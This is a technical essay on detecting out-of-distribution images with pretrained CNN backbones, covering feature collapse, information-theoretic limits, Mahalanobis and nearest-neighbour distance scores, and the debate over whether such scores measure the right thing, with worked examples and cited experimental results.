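A ResNet-50 receives 150,528 numbers for each image (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and passes 2,048 to the head. If an image from a new scanner produces the same feature vector as a familiar image, nothing computed from that vector can reveal the difference. Exact matches are rare, but near matches have almost the same effect. The difference can be lost when software shrinks the image, or inside the backbone, which was trained only to separate ImageNet classes. Full fine-tuning can restore distinctions that the target labels depend on, but its training data contains no unfamiliar images.

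### Two images with the same feature vector

Suppose x is a familiar image, x′ is an unfamiliar one, and φ(x) = φ(x′). Every head computes its probabilities as some function h of the feature vector, so

h(φ(x)) = h(φ(x′))

and both images get the same prediction with the same confidence. Training several heads on the same backbone doesn't help. Each head gives both images the same probabilities, so the average over the heads is the same for both, and so is the disagreement among them, which is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The heads can disagree about x′ only if they disagree just as much about x. The same holds for a probability distribution over heads, and for any score computed from φ alone, such as the distance to the nearest training image in feature space.

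The argument doesn't cover methods that use more than φ. If a developer fine-tunes two backbones separately, x and x′ may have the same features in one and different features in the other. A score that uses earlier layers, as TrustMix does, can also separate images whose last-layer features are similar.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and a detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537. The three-class task had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

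Nearly equal features lead to nearly equal outputs. For a linear head,

‖p(x) − p(x′)‖ ≤ ½ · ‖W‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the head's weights can stretch a vector, and the ½ comes from softmax. If ‖W‖ is 2 and the two feature vectors are 0.01 apart, no class probability can differ by more than 0.01. With a ‖W‖ of 30 the limit is 0.15, so heads with large weights, which linear probing can produce, are more sensitive to small differences in the features.

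### Groups of images

A hospital usually wants to detect a whole group of images, such as everything from a new scanner. Let u be 1 for images from the new scanner and 0 for images from the old one. The image determines its features, and the features determine the detector's score s. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, states that no step in such a chain can add information about u:

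I(u; s) ≤ I(u; φ(x)) ≤ I(u; x)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

A related bound is easier to use. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two groups' feature vectors, which is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For every detector that uses only the features,

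share of unfamiliar images caught ≤ share of familiar images flagged + δ

With δ = 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of familiar images can catch at most 15% of unfamiliar ones, and its AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + δ − δ²/2 = 0.595.

Nobody knows δ for a real backbone, but one can train a detector on examples of both groups and measure how well it separates them. Li and colleagues did this with several networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD photographs, an advantage that a detector in use would not have. The classifier still couldn't separate the groups cleanly on the harder OOD datasets. Even with a very large transformer pretrained on web images, its AUROC on the hardest dataset was below 0.95.

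A nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this remaining error irreducible. They found that some of the evidence is present in the features but hard to use. When they used the OOD images to choose which directions of feature space to keep, the AUROC of a distance-based score rose by more than ten points on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset were often bad for another.

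### Evidence lost before the first layer

Some evidence never reaches the backbone. Suppose a chest X-ray is 2,000 pixels wide and shows a lesion 5 pixels wide, of a kind absent from the training data. To fit a network that takes 224-pixel images, software shrinks the X-ray by a factor of 8.9. The lesion is then

5 × 224 / 2,000 = 0.56 pixels wide

How much of a small lesion survives resizing depends on the method. If each new pixel is the average of the roughly 80 old pixels it replaces, a square lesion of 25 pixels fills at most 31% of one new pixel. A lesion 40 grey levels brighter than its surroundings then brightens that pixel by 12.5 levels, or four neighbouring pixels by about 3 levels each if it falls where they meet. Image noise can easily cause changes of that size. If the software instead keeps only one old pixel from each block, the lesion disappears completely in about 69% of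 positions.

When that happens, the shrunken image is identical to what it would have been without the lesion. The equal-features argument then applies to every network that receives the shrunken image, including separately trained backbones in an ensemble, and to scores that use early layers. More training images don't help. The remedy is a larger input or a crop from the original X-ray, though at 512 by 512 pixels the lesion is still only 1.28 pixels wide.

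### Evidence lost inside the backbone

The backbone also discards information. Most convolutional networks follow their filters with a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero, so −1 and −5 both become zero. Other layers shrink the grid of values. The last step in a ResNet-50 backbone averages a 7-by-7 grid, so two images whose grids hold the same values in different places get the same feature vector.

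Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that two images with the same logits can look very different. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from output to image. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to a ResNet-18's 30.4%. Its output consists of 1,000 logits and a large remainder not used for classification. They combined the logits of one photograph with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. A ResNet-152 can't run backwards, but they adjusted images step by step to match logits approximately on that network too.

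These images have matching logits, which is a weaker condition than matching features. With three classes and 2,048 features, a feature vector can change in 2,045 independent directions without changing the logits, and a score computed from φ might detect such a change. Jacobsen and colleagues also constructed their images, so the experiment doesn't show how often a scanner or camera would produce a match by accident.

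Ordinary images whose features nearly match are the more practical concern. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give this overlap, known as feature collapse, as one reason distances in feature space can fail to reveal OOD images. The surgical instrument classifier that Gutbrod and colleagues tested may be an example. It based its decisions mainly on the parts of the frame that contained instruments, so smoke elsewhere probably changed its features little. In a two-dimensional map of its feature space, the frames from robotic surgery in pigs lay mostly near the "grasper" class. Such maps distort distances, but this one is consistent with the classifier's high confidence when it labelled unfamiliar instruments as graspers.

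Held-out accuracy does not show whether a network's features have collapsed. In *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained two small networks on a toy problem with two classes of points. Both were about 99% accurate, but in one of them the features of the two classes overlapped strongly.

### Making the backbone preserve distances

One way to prevent collapse is to require that different images stay apart. The bi-Lipschitz condition sets a lower and an upper limit on how much the backbone may shrink or stretch the distance between any two images:

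L · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ U · ‖x − x′‖

With L = 0.5 and U = 2, two images that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in the features.

Residual connections make the condition easier to meet. Each block in a ResNet adds its result g(x) to its input x, so the output is x + g(x). If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most α < 1, the whole block multiplies it by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. The x term carries the difference between two images forward, and g(x) changes too little between them to cancel it.

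Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer of g can stretch a vector. During training, it estimates the layer's largest stretch factor and scales the weights down if that factor exceeds a set limit. For example, if the factor is 3 and the limit is 0.9, it multiplies the weights by 0.3. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposed this as a simple way to encourage the bi-Lipschitz condition.

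The guarantee is weak for a deep network. A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so with α = 0.5 the limits multiply to 0.5¹⁶ and 1.5¹⁶, which allows distances to shrink to 1/65,536 of their size or grow 657-fold. A standard ResNet-50 lacks even this guarantee, because some of its blocks shrink the grid and so can't pass their input on unchanged. No continuous function can map 150,528 dimensions into 2,048 without sending some different points to the same place, so at best the condition can hold for the much smaller set of images that occur in practice.

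*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances between the coarse patterns that remain after images are blurred. This might help with a scanner that changes the overall shading, but it doesn't help with a lesion a few pixels wide.

Developers normally impose the constraint during training because it changes the function that the network computes. Scaling down the weights of a finished checkpoint would give every later layer inputs it had not been trained for, and it would not restore details that the early layers had already discarded. Public ImageNet checkpoints usually come from ordinary training, so a developer who wants the constraint has to repeat the pretraining or add the constraint during full fine-tuning. Developers can't add it to a backbone they keep frozen.

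Critics also doubt that distance between raw pixels is the right thing to preserve. Franchi and colleagues call it "potentially uninformative", partly because most images are almost equally far from one another in such high-dimensional spaces. Pixel distance can also understate important changes, such as the lesion in the X-ray. Adding the lesion changes 25 pixels by 40 grey levels each, which moves the image a distance of √(25 × 40²) = 200. If the X-ray is 2,000 pixels high as well as wide, brightening every pixel by a single grey level, which nobody would notice, moves it by √4,000,000 = 2,000. A backbone that preserved these distances perfectly would place the brightened image ten times farther from the original than the image with the lesion.

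Experiments give the constraint limited support. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that it reduced feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. It improved OOD detection on easy datasets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or tissue slides, and it lowered accuracy on shifted images. They suggest the accuracy fell because a network forced to keep details irrelevant to the task may start to rely on them. For instance, a network that kept the colour of digits did worse when the colours changed.

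### Label blindness

Bi-Lipschitz constraints are meant to preserve all differences between inputs. Other theoretical work covers networks trained without them, in the case where training preserves only the information the task requires. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that features learned without labels can be useless for detecting new classes, a failure they call label blindness.

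The theorem treats an image as two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task y depends only on x₁. The features z keep everything needed to predict y and otherwise compress the image as far as possible. Then I(x₂; z) = 0, so the features contain no information about x₂.

The proof can be short. Since the network computes z from the image without randomness, the information it keeps about the image is the entropy of z, and

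H(z) = I(z; y) + H(z | y)

All features that suffice to predict y have the same first term, so compression can reduce only the second. The second term can reach zero because features that keep only y are sufficient. After full compression, z is therefore a function of y. Since y is a function of x₁, which is independent of x₂, z contains no information about x₂.

Suppose a network learns to predict how far photographs of faces have been rotated. The angle is independent of the facial expression, so features that kept only the information needed to predict the angle would contain nothing about expression. A detector built on those features could not tell any new expression from a familiar one.

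Real networks don't compress fully, and the two parts of an image are rarely quite independent. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of information, to argue that detection remains unreliable when the features contain very little information about x₂. But that minimum falls quickly as the information increases. With seven equally common expressions, guessing is wrong 86% of the time, while features with only 0.2 of the 2.8 bits needed to identify the expression lower the minimum to about 65%. Even a little information about x₂ could therefore help detection, although Fano's inequality doesn't guarantee that any detector reaches the minimum.

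### The adjacent OOD test

To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell held out a random quarter of the classes in a dataset and used their images as OOD images. They call these adjacent OOD images, because they come from the same source as the familiar ones and differ only in class. The datasets were faces with seven expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. A ResNet-50 trained on the labels was the baseline, with low confidence as the warning. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three random splits:

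| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained with labels | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match altered copies of an image | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| ResNet-50 trained to predict rotation | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 |
| Model that fills in hidden parts of an image | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| CLIPN, pretrained on captioned web images | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

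The three methods trained without labels or captions were close to guessing on faces and cars. Yet the network trained to match altered copies had an AUROC of 0.997 at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. A developer who tested it only on unrelated images would have missed its weakness on faces and cars.

CLIPN's results depended on its captions. Many name car models and dishes, but images captioned "angry" often show no human face. The labelled baseline also did poorly at separating familiar expressions from new ones. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar faces, it accepted 88% of the faces with new expressions.

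### Features learned from ImageNet labels

An ImageNet backbone learned from labels for a different task. Yang, Yu and Desell write that their theory does not extend to pretraining because pretraining uses labels. But their proof works for any task y, including predicting the ImageNet classes. If the features compressed the images fully, they would contain no information about distinctions that are independent of whatever determines the ImageNet class.

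The full compression condition does not hold, as the car dataset shows. ImageNet has ten broad car classes, so fully compressed features could take only ten values on car photographs. A head could then name at most ten of the dataset's 196 models, which would give an accuracy of about 5%. Yet the MobileNetV2 in *K for the Price of 1* reached 51.4% with only its last layer trained, so its features must have kept a lot of information that the ImageNet task did not need.

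*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) supports this reply. It found that even the logits of an ImageNet classifier contain enough visual detail to reconstruct the objects in a scene and their arrangement. The reconstruction method also worked on other datasets without retraining when the classifier had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. These results are evidence against the idea that collisions like those of Jacobsen and colleagues are common among natural images.

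ImageNet pretraining also improved out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Charpentier and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of uncertainty head. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the average detection score from 85.8 to 89.1 with one head and from 80.0 to 90.2 with the other. The OOD datasets included street numbers, faces and tissue slides, so the benefit was not limited to images like those in ImageNet.

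Training protects only information that helps separate the ImageNet classes, so whether anything else survives is still a matter of luck. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) generated images from the features that an ImageNet ResNet gave to pictures of pure texture, and the results consistently looked like valid images. The features apparently recorded the texture but little about whether it had the shape of an object. This weakness disappeared when the same design was trained on ImageNet photographs whose textures had been altered. The content of pretraining also affects the detection of OOD images. Li and colleagues found that some ConvNeXts and transformers were much better at detecting new classes if their pretraining had included a larger version of ImageNet, which was also the source of the OOD images.

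### What full fine-tuning can repair

Full fine-tuning can separate two training images that have the same features but different labels. Suppose a frozen backbone gives the same feature vector to a dividing cell and to a lookalike. If these are the only two classes, a head minimizes its loss on the pair by assigning 0.5 to each class, giving an NLL of 0.69 per image. When the backbone is trained too, the error p − y points in opposite directions for the two images, so the updates push their features apart and the loss falls.

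An image from a new scanner does not contribute to the fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning may move its features away from those of familiar images or towards them, but only as a side effect, as with feature distortion. Fine-tuning can't help in the resizing example, because resizing removes the lesion before the image reaches the first trainable weight.

Fine-tuning may also remove distinctions that pretraining left in place. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, extended the compression argument to labelled datasets with only one kind of image, such as slides of colon tissue. Whatever marks an image as a tissue slide is the same throughout the training set, so it can't help predict the class, and full compression would discard it. The network could then mistake a photograph of a street number for tissue.

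The tests covered 11 datasets and used both adjacent out-of-distribution (OOD) images and images of an entirely different kind. The table shows how many OOD images each detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, averaged over ten of the datasets, excluding one with unusual outliers. DINOv2 is a transformer pretrained without labels on a broad collection of images.

| Backbone | Score | Adjacent OOD images missed | Images of another kind missed |
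|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fully fine-tuned | nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), fully fine-tuned | nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet), fully fine-tuned | confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |

The first two rows use the same pretrained network and the same kind of score. Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting images of another kind. This is expected if fine-tuning corrects the features using only the target training images.

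The evidence for the ResNet-50 is less direct because the comparison doesn't include a frozen version of it. The network was also fine-tuned unusually aggressively, with 300 passes through the data and a starting learning rate of 0.1. A gentler schedule might have preserved more of the pretrained features.

The ResNet-50's features did not collapse completely either. On the colon slides, confidence missed 53% of the images of another kind, while a score based on distance from the average features of each class, computed from the same network, missed only 12.5%. The features therefore still held information that could identify most of the images that confidence missed. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information in the features directly, and that detection can be poor even when the information is there.

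## Can distance in feature space detect unfamiliar images?

Distance scores flag many unfamiliar images on which a classifier is confident, and they are easy to add to a frozen backbone. How well they work depends heavily on the backbone. In the largest comparison that includes convolutional networks, the best of these still missed about a fifth of OOD images at a threshold that also flagged one familiar image in twenty. Critics argue that some of these errors are unavoidable because being far from the training images is not the same as being OOD. An image's distance also doesn't determine whether the classifier labels it correctly.

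### Mahalanobis distance

On the colon slides in the previous section, distance from the class averages exposed many OOD images that confidence missed. Scores of this kind usually rely on the Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and others proposed for OOD detection in 2018. The developer runs the target training images through the backbone once, computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, and then computes one covariance matrix S for all the classes:

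S = (1/N) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)) (φ(xᵢ) − μ_c(i))ᵀ

where N is the number of training images and c(i) is the class of image i. The matrix records how much the features vary around their class means, and which features vary together. The squared distance from a new image to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the image's score is the smallest of these distances. Because of the inverse S⁻¹, a deviation counts for more in directions where familiar images vary little.

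Suppose a backbone outputs only two features, and two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, the second has one of 0.5, and they vary independently. Image A has features (3, 0) and image B has features (0, 2). In ordinary distance, A is farther from its nearest class mean (3 compared with 2). The squared Mahalanobis distances are

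A: 3²/2² + 0²/0.5² = 2.25
B: 0²/2² + 2²/0.5² = 16

If the features follow a normal distribution, about a third of a class's own images lie farther out than A, but only about one in 3,000 lies farther out than B.

Confidence ranks the two images in the opposite order, so a detector that used confidence instead of distance would flag A instead of B. The best possible head for these classes gives A a confidence of 0.5, because A lies halfway between them. It gives B a confidence of 0.99, because the second feature is irrelevant to the choice between the classes.

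### Other distance and density scores

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and others proposed in 2021, also fits a single normal distribution to all the training images regardless of class. It then subtracts the distance to that distribution, d₀:

r_c(x) = d_c(x) − d₀(x)

This cancels deviations that have nothing to do with any particular class. In the example, the overall mean is (3, 0), and the overall variance of the first feature is 13 (4 within the classes plus 9 between them). For image B and the first class,

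r₁ = 16 − (3²/13 + 16) = −0.69

An image exactly at the first class mean also scores −0.69, so the relative distance does not distinguish B from a typical image of that class. This helps if the second feature records only brightness, but not if it is the only sign of an unfamiliar stain.

Nearest-neighbour detection stores every training feature vector, usually scaled to length 1, and scores a new image by the distance from its feature vector to the k-th closest stored one. It doesn't use means or a covariance matrix, so classes can have any shape, but it weights all directions in feature space equally.

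Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, gives each class its own covariance matrix S_c and adds up the densities:

q(x) = Σ_c π_c · N(φ(x); μ_c, S_c)

Here π_c is the share of training images in class c, and N is the density of a normal distribution. A low q(x) marks an image as unfamiliar. The usual softmax head still supplies the class probabilities, because the model that best describes the features generally isn't the best at predicting the classes.

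Mukhoti and colleagues trained their residual networks with spectral normalisation to limit feature collapse. They tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-O, a collection of OOD photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier is confident about them. With a ResNet-50, the density had an AUROC of 0.594, compared with 0.507 for the entropy of the softmax probabilities. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the figures were 0.517 and 0.505. The method did better on small photographs, where a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 detected street numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for entropy. A developer can fit the same density to a frozen public checkpoint, but the checkpoint will usually lack spectral normalisation.

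### What the scores need

All four scores need one pass of the target training images through the backbone, and none needs OOD images. For a ResNet-50, three classes and 5,000 training images, the requirements are:

| Score | Needs class labels | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | yes | 4.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | yes | 8.4 million |
| Nearest neighbours | no | 10.2 million |
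| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | yes | 12.6 million |

Even the largest of these takes less memory than the ResNet-50 itself. Scoring an image takes roughly 4 to 13 million multiplications, compared with about four billion to run it through the backbone. Storage grows with the number of training images for nearest-neighbour scoring and with the number of classes for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which would need to store 839 million numbers for 200 bird species.

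A shortage of images is a more serious problem than the amount of computation. A developer needs more than 2,048 images to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 2,048 features. With 500 images, the estimated variance is zero in over 1,500 directions, and the formula would divide by zero. To avoid this, developers usually add a small constant to every variance or keep only the directions with the most variance. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty needs more than 2,048 images in every class, which few medical datasets have.

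Even with 5,000 training images, the covariance matrix fits those images too closely. If the features follow a normal distribution, the average squared distance of new familiar images from their class mean will be about 1.7 times that of the training images. A threshold set on the training images would therefore flag far too many familiar images as unfamiliar, so the developer has to set it on held-out images.

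### Normalising the length of the features

Mahalanobis detection works well with some ImageNet networks and badly with others. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of the difference to variation in the length of the feature vectors, ‖φ(x)‖. If each class followed a normal distribution with the same covariance, the lengths within a class would be nearly constant in a space with a thousand or more dimensions. In networks where detection worked badly, the lengths varied far more.

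Suppose a class has its mean at (10, 0), and the shared covariance matrix gives the first feature a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 1. An unfamiliar image with features (10, 10) has a squared distance of 100. Another with features (1, 1), which point in the same direction but are a tenth as long, has a squared distance of only 9²/25 + 1² = 4.24. Images of a single colour, such as plain black, often produce small features, so they can escape detection.

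Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Both images in the example then have features (0.71, 0.71) and get the same score.

Müller and Hein tested 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet, using five OOD datasets that included textures and nature photographs. For six of the convolutional networks, the table shows the average percentage of OOD images that each score missed when it accepted 95% of familiar images. "21k" marks networks first pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet.

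| Network | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 66.4 | 52.0 | 44.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 57.0 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 41.1 | 37.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 61.4 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, 21k | 41.7 | 37.2 | 33.6 | 31.7 | 24.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, 21k | 35.0 | 30.8 | 27.8 | 25.8 | 18.8 |

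Normalising improved the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 41 of the 44 networks. The standard ResNet-50 was the only convolutional network where it didn't help, but both versions of the distance still missed far fewer unfamiliar images there than confidence did.

The ranking of the scores depends on the OOD images. Most of the five datasets contain some photographs that show ImageNet classes. On NINCO, which its creators cleaned of such photographs, the ResNet-50 missed 69.9% of the OOD images with the ordinary distance, 61.0% after normalising and 58.2% with the relative distance. Averaged over the five datasets, however, the relative distance was clearly worse than the ordinary one. Perhaps the relative distance discards the kind of general deviation that helps detect a texture but not a new animal species.

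For ConvNeXt-B, the larger pretraining dataset mattered more than the choice of distance score. Some of this benefit may come from OOD classes appearing in the pretraining data, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Even the ConvNeXtV2-L, which has the best result in the table, would produce many false alarms where OOD images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were OOD, it would flag 81 of them, along with 495 familiar images.

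These networks classified ImageNet's own classes, so the results don't directly cover transfer to a new task. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, a small ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21k missed 60.6% of out-of-distribution images when confidence was used to detect them, 52.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, and 42.7% with that distance after normalising. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-18 were 80.6%, 79.5% and 72.9%.

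### How pretraining and fine-tuning change detection

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, studied how training shapes the features used to compute these distances. The model families they describe are transformers, and they use "fine-tuning" to mean training on ImageNet a model already pretrained, often on a larger dataset.

Pretraining on large, varied datasets spread the variation within classes over more directions. Fine-tuning mostly moved the class means farther apart while preserving the variation around them. That should help a distance score, but fine-tuning was not essential. On NINCO, the relative distance consistently beat the ordinary one, and it helped most in networks without ImageNet fine-tuning, some of which matched or surpassed their fine-tuned versions. Accuracy was a poor predictor of detection, since networks whose accuracy differed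 by more than ten percentage points could detect OOD images about equally well.

Janiak and colleagues found that detection in one transformer was best when they used only the half of the directions with the least variance. Image B in the example was also unusual only in the direction with less variance. Developers with few images may therefore discard useful evidence if they keep only the high-variance directions.

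Janiak and colleagues also found that full normalisation is not always best. They divided the features by ‖φ(x)‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the length unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Across 12 transformers, full normalisation reduced the average share of missed OOD images only from 37.2% to 36.0%, and detection got worse for two of the networks.

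They proposed choosing β from two properties of the features of familiar images, because a developer has no OOD images to tune it on. The properties are the number of dimensions over which features vary in a small neighbourhood and how steeply the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. When they compared networks without normalisation, the product of the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 with how well the ordinary distance detected OOD images. The product is a useful diagnostic, but nobody has shown that it works for ImageNet CNNs.

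### Detection without labels or fine-tuning

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used no class labels. They kept the backbone frozen, fitted one normal distribution to the features of all the familiar images, and scored each image by its distance from that distribution. This distance is the d₀ term of the relative distance, used by itself.

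All their image backbones were transformers: three sizes of DINOv3, two earlier DINO models and an older model trained with labels. The table gives the AUROC for the three DINOv3 models. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and SSB-hard contains photographs of classes that are similar to those but not among them.

| Familiar → OOD | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
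| CIFAR-10 → street numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 → SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 → NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

Barkley and colleagues also built a more elaborate detector by training a small diffusion model, with about eight million weights, on the frozen features to learn their local structure. On ImageNet-200, the average AUROCs of the two detectors differed by 0.093 with the small backbone but by only 0.005 with the large one, so the simple distance worked nearly as well when the features were good enough.

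The larger models improved detection most on the difficult tests and made it slightly worse for street numbers. Newer pretraining also made little difference on easy tests. In seven of nine pairs of small-image datasets, the older transformer and the DINOv3 model of the same size both scored at least 0.996.

DINOv3's pretraining images came from the web and probably included many objects like those in the OOD datasets. This pretraining may not help in the same way with detecting images from a new scanner or stain. Barkley and colleagues did not test DINOv3's ConvNeXt versions, so it is unknown whether the finding extends to convolutional networks.

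### The objection that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement of this kind can solve the underlying problem. Distance measures whether an image's features are unusual, and confidence measures whether the classifier is undecided between the classes it knows. Neither measures the probability that the image came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio

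p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

and the familiar images provide information only about the denominator.

Their simplest example has a single feature with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for OOD ones. Distance from 0, the true centre of the familiar images, has an AUROC of 0.855. Placing the centre far below 0 models the familiar images less accurately but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then increases with the feature, which is the best possible rule here. If the OOD images were centred on −2 instead, the same rule would have an AUROC of 0.079, and we can't tell from the familiar images alone which case applies.

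Li and colleagues found something similar in a real network. They fitted the Mahalanobis model to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As the model fitted familiar images less well, it became steadily better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of photographs of new classes. This weakens Müller and Hein's explanation of their own results, that normalising the features improves detection by making them fit a normal distribution better. Better fit and better detection may go together in many networks without one causing the other.

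Confidence can be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label, so a good classifier should be undecided about them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used confidence and similar scores to distinguish only these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. A ResNet-50 was also as confident on unfamiliar photographs of striped textures as on familiar images.

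They also tested several popular remedies on convolutional networks:

- **Adding a distance score to a confidence score.** This improved the detection of textures in some networks but gave no clear advantage on other OOD images.
- **Adding an "unseen" class.** A ResNet-18 learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters or mice, which are more closely related to the familiar classes.
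- **Training for low confidence on outliers.** This helped a ResNet-18 detect most kinds of OOD image, but reduced its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%.
- **Measuring epistemic uncertainty about the head.** This uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, although OOD images still exist. With a frozen ResNet-18, more training images made detection worse.

Li and colleagues call the errors caused by overlapping features irreducible and conclude that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect OOD images is fundamentally flawed.

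### How far the objection reaches

One can accept the argument about Bayes' rule and still use distance, because any detector built without OOD images has to assume something about how they differ from familiar ones. The assumption that they have unusual features is often right, though not always. In the ConvNeXtV2-L, relying on this assumption cut the share of missed OOD images from 35.0% to 18.8%.

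The overlap between familiar and OOD features also depends on the backbone. Barkley and colleagues don't discuss the objection, but their results are the best evidence for the defence because the same simple distance went from an AUROC of 0.700 on NINCO to 0.908 with a larger backbone. Li and colleagues grant that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, but they answer that progress on difficult OOD images is slow and that errors remain even in the largest model they tested.

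The objection means that a distance-based detector can't be guaranteed to work, but it can still be useful. The objection is more serious for a developer using an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, which missed about half of the OOD images even with its best distance score, than for one using a large, broadly pretrained transformer. If developers can name the likely problem, such as a particular new scanner, they can collect some of its images and train a detector on them instead of guessing. However, the experiment with the unseen class showed that such a detector may not recognise anything else.

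### Unfamiliar or misclassified?

A hospital usually wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, which is different from whether the image is unfamiliar. Suppose it tests a classifier on 1,000 familiar images, and the classifier gets 950 right. It then adds 100 images from a new scanner, of which the classifier gets 70 right, and 100 slides of the wrong kind, all of which it gets wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images flags only the 200 added images and has an AUROC of 1. But 70 of those 200 images were classified correctly, and the detector misses the 50 errors on familiar images. As a predictor of errors, its AUROC is only 0.83.

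Improving the classifier can increase the number of unnecessary warnings. If better training raised the number of correct answers on the new scanner from 70 to 95, the same perfect detector would give 95 unnecessary warnings instead of 70. Li and colleagues make the related point that developers try to make a classifier's predictions insensitive to changes that don't affect the right answer, so those predictions are a poor way to detect such changes.

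Mukhoti and colleagues deal with part of the problem by keeping two scores separate. If the feature density is low, the user should not trust the prediction, whatever its confidence. If the density is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the image is ambiguous between known classes. In the two-feature example, the two scores would mark image B as unfamiliar and image A as ambiguous, whereas a single combined score could give both the same value. The method would still reject the 70 correctly classified images from the new scanner if their features were unusual enough. The hospital needs labels for some of the new scanner's images to measure how often that happens and how well the density score separates wrong predictions from right ones.

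## How much do equally accurate fine-tuned networks disagree, and do ensembles show it?

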